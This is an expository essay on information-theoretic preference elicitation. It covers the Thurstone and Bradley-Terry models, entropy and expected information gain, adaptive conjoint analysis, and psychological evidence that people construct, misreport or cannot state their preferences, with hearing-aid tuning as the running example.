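# Learning preferences that people cannot state: information-theoretic methods of preference elicitation

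## What it takes to learn a preference from answers

Preference elicitation means learning what a person prefers by asking them questions or offering them choices. Food companies do it with tasters, market researchers with shoppers, and AI developers with the people who judge the output of their language models. In the information-theoretic approach, the learner treats the person's preference as an unknown quantity, measures uncertainty about it in bits, and picks the questions whose answers should remove the most uncertainty. The psychology behind this approach dates from the 1920s, and the measure of uncertainty from 1948. The newest systems that use it are language models that choose which questions to ask.

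A hearing aid amplifies each band of frequencies by its own amount, called the gain, and a clinician sets the first gains from a hearing test. The wearer can listen to a voice under two settings and say which sounds better, but usually cannot say which gains they want in decibels. Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues (2021), who all work for the hearing-aid maker GN, start from this case in *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*. They write that preferences are often unknown even to users and that the space of choices is infinite. Even with only eight levels for each of ten bands, there are 8¹⁰ combinations, just over a billion.

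Answers are scarce because comparisons take time that a clinic does not have. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* compared settings in pairs, and it also cites a survey of 251 audiologists in which 58% kept the manufacturer's defaults for noise reduction and 38% relied on their own expertise. So the problem is to find the best option in a very large or infinite set from a handful of answers.

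A query is any question or choice put to the person. The most important query in this field is the pairwise comparison, which asks which of two options is better. *A Survey of Preference Elicitation* (Dennis and Healey, 2005) lists alternatives, such as asking for an option's rank or for a number, but people often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put an accurate value on either. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) adds that pairs are practical for tastes, smells and sounds because the senses tire, so it helps to judge few samples at a time. A single answer shows which option is better, but not by how much.

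### Four ways of not knowing

People may lack access to their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that when asked to explain a judgment, they answer from a theory of what would plausibly cause it. In one experiment they review, volunteers took electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to repeat it, some for a good reason and some for a flimsy one. Those with the flimsy reason learned better the second time and showed weaker skin responses, as though the shocks hurt less, yet they did not report significantly less pain. This is a reason to ask people for choices rather than explanations. It also suggests that even simple self-reports may be wrong, since one might have expected people to report pain correctly.

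Inexperience is another obstacle, because people cannot report how much they like a setting they have never heard. Ignatenko and colleagues point out that learning this by trial and error might take an endless number of trials. A model can help if it uses the options a person has tried to predict how much they would like the rest.

Some people know what they like but cannot translate it into settings. A hearing aid wearer says the sound is "tinny", and the clinician has to turn that into a change of gain in some frequency band. *Real-life and real-time hearing aid experiences* (Vercammen, Oosthuizen and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts since 1979 to build a shared vocabulary for this, and reports that listeners with hearing loss agree little on which words fit which sounds, even when they choose from a fixed list in a laboratory. The settings also interact, so a wearer who understood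 every setting might still not know which one to change.

Finally, the person may not have formed a preference yet, and may put one together while answering "A or B?". Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, illustrates the idea with an old joke, used earlier by Tversky and Thaler, about a baseball umpire who insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, think this is unavoidable because nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people must derive specific preferences from more basic values.

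Someone who lacks insight, experience or vocabulary may still have a fixed preference for the learner to find. If the person has not yet formed a preference, there may be nothing fixed to find, and *Knowing What You Want* (1988) warns that the method of asking can then become a major force in shaping the values people express. The two cases can be hard to distinguish, because hearing a new setting for the first time might reveal an existing liking or create one, and the person's answer would sound the same. How often people construct preferences is an empirical question that experimenters have long studied.

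### From an answer to a belief

The standard mathematics begins by assuming that there is something to find. A utility function u gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. The preference parameter, θ, is the unknown quantity that fixes this function. In the model that Ignatenko and colleagues use, cut down to one dial, θ is the person's ideal position and

$$u(x;\theta) = -\sqrt{\lambda}\,|x-\theta|,$$

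so that liking falls off steadily on both sides of the ideal, faster for a person with a larger sensitivity λ. They state the assumption openly: a preference exists, and it has a single peak.

The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values θ might have. It also needs a response model, which gives the probability of each answer for any θ and any query. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over θ after the answers have come in:

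$$p(\theta \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,\prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid \theta, \text{query}_i).$$

Each candidate θ gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what the person said. Multiplying the likelihoods of the answers treats them as independent given θ, so a person who remembers an earlier answer and sticks to it to stay consistent will make the learner overconfident.

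Two response models for comparisons dominate. The older dates from 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the fact that one observer, shown the same pair on different occasions, gives different verdicts. Thurstone concluded that the impression an object makes is not fixed and fluctuates around a most common value. In the simplest version of the model each option's momentary value is its utility plus an independent, normally distributed error, all errors having the same spread, and the person picks whichever is higher at that moment. With errors of standard deviation 1, the difference between two of them has standard deviation √2, and so

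$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probit model. Someone who picks A in 76 trials out of 100 has, on this scale, a utility for A about one unit above B.

The other model usually carries the names of Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it to rate chess players in the 1920s. Every option has a positive worth π, and

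$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}, \qquad u=\log \pi.$$

Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B three to one and B beats C three to one, A beats C nine to one. The model can therefore predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product in which tasters never compared versions 3 and 4. The fitted worths of these two versions, 0.229 and 0.143, still imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time. Tasters did compare versions 1 and 2, and the model predicts that version 2 would win 116 of those 140 trials. It won 112.

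Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that Thurstone's model takes the logistic form if the errors have an extreme-value distribution instead of a normal one, and that the logistic and probit models usually fit data about equally well. They differ mainly in how much probability they give to blunders. When the curves are scaled to match in the middle, a gap between options that gives one wrong answer in about 740 under the probit model gives one in about 165 under the logistic model. A single careless click therefore misleads a probit learner more.

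Pooling answers from people with different θ can also hide their individual preferences. In a small example from 1952, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of the 10 comparisons that included it, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled data show almost no preference among the diets, which is not true of either judge.

### What the noise stands for

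The answers depend only on the ratio of utility to noise. A person with strong preferences and erratic judgment produces the same data as one with mild preferences and steady judgment, which is why Ignatenko and colleagues can fix the noise at 1 and let λ account for the rest. "Noise" here means anything that makes answers vary while θ stays fixed: fluctuating perception, lapses of attention, slips of the finger, and any influence on the choice that the utility function omits.

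People's answers about their preferences can be very noisy. In *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments*, Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor (2021) played pairs of speech clips to 29 adults with hearing-aid experience, who judged the second clip "better", "worse" or "no different". When the gain was the same in both clips, listeners still called the second better or worse about 16% of the time, though some of that may reflect the words, since the clips were successive parts of a story. The researchers counted a listener as reliable on an adjustment if at least seven of ten repeated judgments agreed. The median listener was reliable on 67% of adjustments with two-second clips and 75% with longer ones.

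The noise term can account for only some of the people who have no preference. In either model, someone who answers at random looks like someone whose utility is nearly flat, so the learner ends up appropriately unsure. Someone who gives consistent answers that depend on how the learner asked is harder to handle. Consistent answers count as evidence, so the posterior narrows around some θ whether or not θ existed before the questions. Bayes' rule only distributes probability among the possibilities in the prior, which normally don't include "there is no θ".

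### Counting in bits

To say how far the learner still has to go, one needs a measure of uncertainty. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied it for telephone and telegraph engineering. When all possibilities are equally likely, the measure is the logarithm of their number, and base 2 gives the answer in bits. For unequal probabilities the general formula is the entropy,

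$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

Suppose a dial has eight settings, each equally likely to be the person's favourite, θ. The entropy of θ is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the person's liking drops by the same amount with every step away from θ, their answer to "4 or 5?" shows which half of the dial θ is in. If they say 4, "2 or 3?" halves what remains, and if they then say 2, "1 or 2?" identifies θ. Three error-free answers therefore remove all three bits of uncertainty.

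Much of that efficiency comes from assuming a single peak. If the eight utilities can come in any order, a win for 4 over 5 eliminates only setting 5. The chance that 4 is the favourite rises to a quarter, the other six stay at an eighth each, and the entropy falls only to 2.75 bits. Finding the favourite now takes seven comparisons, and a full ranking takes at least sixteen. *Efficient Personalization of Amplification in Hearing Aids via Multi-band Bayesian Machine Learning* (2024) simulates this unstructured case, with eight gain levels in one band and a random utility for each. The learner compared all 28 possible pairs to estimate the whole utility curve, which takes more information than finding the favourite, and its estimates came close to the true values.

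Errors can remove most of the information in an answer. Suppose that each step in utility on the single-peaked dial triples the odds of a correct answer in the logistic model. Settings 4 and 5 always differ by one step, whatever θ is, so the person answers correctly three times in four. After one answer of "4", settings 1 to 4 have a probability of 0.1875 each and settings 5 to 8 have 0.0625 each. The entropy has fallen from 3 bits to 2.81, so the answer provided 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit if the person never made errors. A second answer of "4", with an independent error, raises the probability of the lower half from 75% to 90%. Comparing 2 with 7 splits the dial at the same place but can provide more information, because for someone whose favourite is 1 the gap is five steps and the odds of a correct answer are 243 to one. Choosing which question to ask is therefore a separate problem,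 which expected information gain addresses.

No finite number of answers can determine the exact setting θ of a dial that turns smoothly. Each error-free answer that halves the remaining range adds one bit of precision, so three answers place θ within an eighth of the range and ten within a thousandth. Shannon likewise observed that specifying a continuous signal exactly would take infinitely many binary digits, but that in practice one only wants the signal to within some tolerance. Fixing a tolerance makes even large problems finite. Ten independent dials, each known to an eighth of its range, come to 30 bits, so thirty perfect answers could in principle single out one combination in a billion. If no answer is right more than three times in four, the same task takes about 160 answers.

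The right tolerance depends on the person. In the experiment by Whitmer and colleagues, high-frequency gain had to fall by about 12 decibels before the average listener called the change better or worse in 55% of trials. Locating θ to half a decibel at those frequencies would use up questions on a difference the wearer would hardly notice.

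## 1927 to 2008: do people know what they prefer?

Fitting Thurstone's model of comparisons to a person's answers gives a scale value for every option, but the person need not have had these values in mind. Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". The scale is the spacing of the options that makes an observer's fluctuating impressions of each one follow a normal distribution. If a spacing that works for one option fails for its neighbours, the observer has no such scale. The simpler versions of the model also assume that seeing one option does not change the impression of the other. Thurstone knew that this assumption fails for lifted weights and shades of grey, where contrast exaggerates differences, but thought it fairly safe for complex things such as handwriting.

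Utility theory makes the bolder assumption that the same underlying values determine people's choices, their ratings and the prices they would pay. If so, people should choose the option they would pay more for, give much the same answer a year later, and ignore details that have nothing to do with the options. From the 1960s onwards, experimenters tested each of these predictions.

### Answers without opinions

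Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked a panel of American voters the same policy questions several times. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing coins. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded in 1964 that many of the answers came from people who had no opinion on the matter but answered anyway. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

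The timing of the changes supported this, because answers from the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. If opinions had changed gradually, the first answers would have been worse predictors. Converse proposed that some people hold fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. For thirteen in twenty people to answer the same way twice, about 30% must have opinions, since 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, but less well for the others.

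The same figure results if everyone has a fixed leaning and expresses it 77% of the time, because two interviews then agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. Both accounts also predict that 47.5% of people will take the same side three times running, so when answers are reduced to two sides, three interviews are not enough to distinguish a missing preference from a noisy one. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that, after correction for measurement error, the underlying attitudes were very stable. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974), which used the same panel, also rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of the public have true attitudes. Converse, however, had found that people who raised an issue unprompted answered the standard question about it much more consistently, so vague wording cannot be the whole explanation.

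Non-attitudes are the clearest example of unformed preferences. They cause few problems for a learner that models one person at a time, because they only leave its estimates uncertain. They distort pooled data more. If 30% of people have a view and split 80 to 20, and the rest answer at random, the poll will show about 59 to 41.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about the same bets in two ways. One pair consisted of a safe bet with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a risky bet with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell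 each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% never made it. The students rated their preferences as just as strong in the choices they reversed as in their consistent ones, so they were not indifferent when they reversed.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then checked whether careless errors could explain this. Suppose that a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and makes independent errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which the safe bet wins both ways, d the share in which the risky bet does, b the share in which people choose the safe bet but price the risky one higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. The error rates cancel, leaving

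$$\frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)} = p(1-p).$$

The right-hand side can never exceed 0.25, but the left-hand side did in all three experiments. In the first, a, b, c and d were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, which makes the left-hand side 0.29. The model comes closest to the data when p is one half, but the two kinds of reversal should then be equally common, and in the first experiment one was almost fourteen times as common as the other.

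The second experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, showed where the difference came from. When the risky bet had the larger possible loss, more people chose the safe one, but their prices hardly changed. When the risky bet offered a much larger win, people priced it higher but were no more likely to choose it. Lichtenstein and Slovic inferred that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little. One participant explained that a bet's worth had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

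The reversals persisted when students played for real money. Fourteen students in the third experiment played their bets on a roulette wheel, after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen the safe bet over the risky one three times out of three, while pricing the safe bet at 400 points each time and the risky one at 500, 650 and 550. Someone could sell this student the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe one and buy that back for 400, gaining 150 points each time. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found similar reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

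So a single utility function with random error cannot account for both people's choices between bets and the prices they put on them, but one with a separate bias for each kind of question might. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman reported in 1990 that overpricing of the risky bet alone explained about two thirds of reversals, and circular preferences only about a tenth. This fits the idea that people have trouble converting a preference into dollars at least as well as it fits the idea that they have no formed preference. A learner could add a term to its response model that makes a bet's stated price rise with the amount to win. It would still have to assume that choices reflect θ more accurately than prices do, and the reversals alone do not show whether that is true.

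### Reasons, and what asking for them does

People cannot correct for an influence they have not noticed. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers may hold off on choosing the first items they see in favour of later ones.

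This result is good evidence that people lack access to what influences their choices, but it is only a minor problem for the model. Identical stockings presumably have identical utilities, so a learner can treat the effect as a bonus for position. On the logistic scale, a four-to-one ratio corresponds to a bonus of log 4, or about 1.4 units. A learner that shuffles the positions and estimates the bonus can still recover θ.

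Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that position is a cause of the decision process, not part of the process itself, so failing to report it does not show that people are wrong about how they decided.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can report how they choose, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies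 had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also reported the weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were probably not just inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

These results are compatible with the stockings experiment, because Morris and colleagues gave people a list of labelled attributes and asked about those, while Nisbett and Wilson looked at an influence no shopper would think to list. For homes and films, then, it may be worth asking people directly what matters to them. The form of the utility function was a bigger problem, because only 40% of participants chose as though they were adding up all the weighted attributes. Simpler rules fitted the other participants' choices better.

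Asking people to explain their preferences can also change the preferences they report. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The ratings of the students who analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.11 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.55 for the other students, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Analysing their reasons again moved their choices away from expert opinion, and so did rating every course on every attribute.

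Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons shift weight to whatever comes to mind as a plausible reason, and that people who rate many attributes make more moderate judgments and distinguish less between the options. In a response model, rating many attributes shrinks the utility differences, which is equivalent to adding noise. Looking for reasons changes the weights themselves, so the learner estimates the wrong θ, and more answers of the same kind will not correct it.

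People can disagree with experts about jam without being wrong, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. Forty-three women evaluated five posters and took one home. Of those who had not analysed their reasons, 95% chose a Monet or a Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who had. The rest of the women chose a humorous poster, such as a cat on a rope. When a researcher phoned about 25 days later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the other women, although both groups had liked their posters equally on the day. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the women who analysed their reasons had since returned to their usual way of judging pictures. If that is right, these women had a fairly stable taste, which analysing their reasons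 temporarily hid.

The jam result has other possible explanations. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks point out, in a book extract in *The MIT Press Reader*, that most students tasted all five jams before giving their reasons, so they may have mixed up the tastes. They add that the students' ratings matched the reasons they had given. Students with no vocabulary for jam may have given the reasons they could put into words and then rated the jams to match. An interviewer who wants to know what someone likes would do well to ask for a choice before asking for an explanation.

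### Defending a choice they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues took this further in a 2005 paper in *Science*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in only about 13% of these trials, and in at most 26% counting later reports of suspicion. When they missed the swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they presented it as a way to revive the study of introspection, since they knew of no research programme that had continued Nisbett and Wilson's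 work.

Shoppers did little better with jam and tea than participants had with faces, so the result does not seem to depend on faces being hard to describe or on the two options looking alike. In the supermarket experiment in *Choice Blindness in Consumer Tasting*, shoppers sampled two varieties, picked one, and then received the other from a secretly switched container. They detected fewer than a third of the switches, even when the tastes were very different.

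Choice blindness alone supports the view that people lack access to their reasons, but it is weak evidence about θ. A person may choose from a stable preference and then forget which photograph they picked. Follow-up studies raise a more serious problem for a learner, because in them a false belief about an earlier answer changed later ones. In a 2014 paper by Johansson, Hall and others, people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found shifts in political attitudes that lasted up to a week after people had defended answers they had not given. A model with a fixed θ and independent errors cannot represent this effect, and a system that tells users "you prefer X" after one mistaken click could produce it.

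### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that constructed preferences can still look orderly. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would pay that much for each of six products, including wines and computer accessories. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Those with numbers above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

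Since students might know shop prices, the researchers also used an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which has no market price. They first asked 132 students whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents or, for other students, 50 cents. The students then named their own prices for hearing it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Everyone wanted more for longer sounds, but those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. The gap did not close during the session.

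A simple way to write this down is

$$\text{price}(x) = c \cdot v(x),$$

where v gives the relative value of the options and c sets the overall level. The experiments suggest that people have a usable v and take c from whatever number they meet first. This is the finding here that comes closest to breaking the assumption of a fixed θ. If θ includes c, then part of it did not exist before the first question, however confident a run of consistent prices makes the learner. Pairwise comparisons avoid some of the problem, because c does not affect whether the keyboard beats the trackball. It does affect a choice between the keyboard and $30.

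Later experiments found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) reported that arbitrary numbers had little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods or accept for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound and got a much smaller difference that was not statistically significant. A meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found a moderate average effect of anchors on prices. Anchors probably do shift stated prices, but a learner should not assume that prices will triple as they did for the keyboard. These results could fit either explanation, that people were inexperienced with the goods or that they had not formed a price.

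### Constructed, discovered or inherent

By 1995 Slovic thought the evidence supported the general thesis that people construct preferences when asked, rather than consulting a complete ranking of options. The preferences they construct depend on the considerations that the question brings to mind. Pricing a gamble draws attention to the winnings, while choosing between gambles draws attention to the odds. This does not mean that answers are random or that people have no values.

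It helps to split the utility that drives an answer into two parts:

$$u(x;\theta) + \delta(x,\text{context}).$$

The first part comes from the person, and δ is whatever the wording, the other options or the kind of question adds. δ is noise if it varies haphazardly and bias if it follows the context. A learner can measure the bias by asking in several ways. In the strongest version of Slovic's thesis, there is no θ to find. In a weaker version, people do have values, but the context changes how they weigh them.

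Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this weaker reading in *Position*, which applies this literature to the people who rate the output of AI systems. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can sensibly use. They worry that a standard response model treats this person the same as someone who has no view, or someone who responds to the order in which the options appear.

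Charles Plott, an economist who had tried and failed to make preference reversals disappear with better incentives, proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences. In his account, people act on impulse in an unfamiliar task, but with practice, feedback and real stakes their choices come to reflect what they consistently want. In the notation above, δ shrinks with experience. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews offer some support. Of eleven students who had reversed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after seeing how a cycle of trades could lose them points, though two insisted that their original answers were right. Chu and Chu (1990) used such cycles to take real money from people, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds.

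But agreement after practice does not prove that people have discovered their preferences. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) ran repeated auctions and found that people's bids moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. Such bidders become more consistent because they have picked up a number from the market, much as others did from the social security digits. To support Plott, an experiment would have to show that people who start from different numbers end up with the same valuations.

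In 2008, Itamar Simonson argued that researchers had studied the construction of preferences so thoroughly that they had neglected the preferences people already have. He distinguished constructed preferences from inherent ones, which may lie dormant until a person experiences the right product. The paper's title includes the question "Will I like a 'medium' pillow?" A shopper may pick the medium pillow because it is the middle option, but whether they sleep well on it does not depend on what else was on the shelf. Here θ exists before the question, but because of inexperience the person cannot tell what it is from a description. The remedy is to let people try things before asking them to compare them.

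The poster results fit Simonson's account well, since people's usual taste seems to have returned once they had lived with the picture. The results for the unpleasant sound fit it badly, because the two groups' prices stayed apart even though the students had heard the sound before naming a price and kept hearing it afterward. They may have known exactly how much they disliked the noise and still had no idea what that was worth in cents. They might easily have chosen between ten seconds of that sound and ten seconds of another.

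## 1956 to 2010: deciding which question to ask

Even when a person has a stable preference, most questions a learner could ask would reveal little about it. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a way to score an experiment before running it. He used Shannon's entropy to measure how much the experimenter should expect to learn, for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". In preference elicitation, the experiment is a question and the result is the person's answer, so a learner can use the measure to choose what to ask. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer report in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2010) that statisticians widely use the measure to design experiments and to choose prior distributions.

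### Expected information gain

Before the query q, the learner's uncertainty about the preference parameter is H(θ). After an answer y it will be H(θ | y, q). Since the learner does not yet know the answer, it averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \sum_y P(y\mid q)\,H(\theta\mid y,q).$$

The expected information gain is never negative, although a single answer can leave the learner less certain than before. Suppose the learner is 90% sure that someone prefers A, and that the person answers correctly nine times in ten. If the answer is "B", the learner becomes only 50% sure, and the entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. But the learner has an 82% chance of hearing "A", and on average the question removes 0.21 bits.

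A second form of the same quantity is often easier to use. The total uncertainty about θ and the answer together is the same whichever the learner finds out first, so

$$H(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y\mid\theta,q)\big] = H(y\mid q) + \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta\mid y,q)\big],$$

and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(y\mid q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y\mid\theta,q)\big].$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew θ. A question is good when the learner is unsure of the answer, but each hypothesis about the person makes one answer very likely.

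Suppose two hypotheses about a person are equally likely, and they predict opposite answers with 90% confidence. Both answers are then equally likely overall, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either hypothesis the answer has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the question yields 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Now suppose the person is indifferent under both hypotheses. The two answers are again equally likely, but they would remain so even if θ were known, so the question yields 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A learner that picked the question with the least predictable answer could not distinguish between these two cases.

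The formula also determines which settings to compare on the dial with eight positions, where each step away from the favourite divides the odds of choosing a setting by three. Comparing 4 with 5 yields 0.19 bits, and comparing 2 with 7 yields 0.72. The best of all 28 pairs is 1 and 8, at 0.73 bits, because most wearers' favourites are much closer to one end than the other. This result assumes that liking falls at the same rate all the way to the ends of the dial. If a wearer finds both extremes equally useless, their actual answer will contain almost no information.

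*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses the second form to train language models to ask better questions. The learner samples plausible values of θ, works out how likely each answer is under each value, and averages over the sample. It doesn't have to compute a posterior for each answer the person might give.

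The score depends only on the learner's model. If the model includes only hypotheses in which the person has a clear view, but the person has none, the question still scores 0.531 bits and the learner will treat a random answer as evidence. Adding a third, equally likely hypothesis that the person is indifferent lowers the score to 0.354 bits. But one answer cannot show whether this hypothesis is true, because its probability stays at exactly one third. The learner would have to ask again and see whether the answers agree.

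### Expected value of information

The number of bits a question yields does not depend on whether the answer would affect a decision. Suppose a clinic stocks hearing aids only in grey, and the learner thinks a wearer is equally likely to prefer grey or blue. Asking about colour would yield a full bit but could not change which hearing aid the wearer gets. Suppose also that the wearer will get 10 units of utility from one of two sound programs and none from the other, and that the learner is 90% sure which is which. Asking about the programs would yield only 0.469 bits, but an error-free answer would raise the expected payoff from 9 to 10.

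The expected value of information captures this difference. It is the average improvement in the final decision:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \sum_y P(y\mid q)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}\big[u(x;\theta)\mid y,q\big] \;-\; \max_x \mathbb{E}\big[u(x;\theta)\big].$$

For each possible answer, the learner finds the option x it would then recommend and the value of that option. It averages these values and subtracts the value of the best recommendation it could make now. The question about colour scores 0 and the one about programs scores 1. Since the score is in units of utility, the learner can compare it with the effort a question requires, and it should skip the question about programs if answering would take the wearer more than 1 unit of effort.

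Under the value criterion, a question has zero value if no answer would change the recommendation, however much the learner would find out. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) prefer this criterion for recommender systems in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, because often only a little of what a system could learn about a user affects what it should recommend.

Information gain has advantages too. It does not require a list of the decisions to come, so it suits a learner building a profile for many later uses. It also makes weaker assumptions about utility, because it does not average utilities over different hypotheses about a person. Such averaging assumes that 10 units mean the same under each hypothesis. Boutilier acknowledges in a footnote to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) that this assumption needs justification, and suggests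 that doubtful readers think of utility as money.

### Conjoint analysis

Market researchers use conjoint analysis to estimate how much each feature of a product matters to buyers. In the choice-based version, a respondent sees several complete products, such as cameras that differ in price, styling and picture quality, and picks one. The model gives every feature level a number, called its partworth, and adds up the partworths to get a product's utility. Here θ is the list of one person's partworths.

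Most such studies gave everyone the same questions or chose them at random, and pooled the answers because one person rarely answers enough questions to determine their partworths. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, instead chose each question based on the respondent's earlier answers. They represented all the partworths consistent with those answers as a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Each new choice rules out part of the region, and the algorithm looks for questions whose possible answers divide it into equal parts.

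This is a special case of maximising expected information gain. If people never make errors, θ determines the answer, so the second term in the formula is zero. The best question is then any question whose options are all equally likely to be chosen. With four products, it yields two bits. Toubia and colleagues call this choice balance. The respondent need not like the options equally. With two products, half of the remaining candidates for θ may imply a strong preference for one and half for the other, so the learner cannot predict the choice but the respondent finds it easy.

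Many cuts can halve a region. If the region is long and thin, Toubia and colleagues cut across its length, because they know least about the respondent in that direction. A halving cut along the length would yield just as many bits if respondents made no errors. If they make errors, cutting across is usually more informative, because most of the candidate preferences are then far from the boundary, and a respondent with those preferences would answer reliably.

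The researchers tested the method on simulated respondents who each answered 16 questions. When respondents answered accurately, adaptive questions gave the best estimates, though only slightly better than random ones. With a standard statistical method that also uses other respondents' answers, the average error was 0.570 for adaptive questions and 0.595 for random ones when tastes varied widely, and 0.418 and 0.446 when they varied less. When respondents made many errors and had similar tastes, a fixed set of questions did better than the adaptive ones, with an error of 0.964 against 1.033. The algorithm treats every answer as correct, so one mistake can remove the part of the region that contains the true θ, and all later questions are then chosen for the wrong part. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* later addressed this by allowing for response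 errors when choosing questions.

Toubia and colleagues also used the method to help a business school redesign its programmes for executives. There were 11,664 possible programmes, and each of 354 people answered 12 questions, choosing one of four programmes each time. The estimates at the centre of each person's final region reproduced all 12 of that person's choices. The researchers point out that the design guarantees this, so it is not evidence that the respondents had consistent preferences. Every option in every question is the best one under some θ that fits the earlier answers, so any sequence of answers fits some θ, even one produced by clicking at random.

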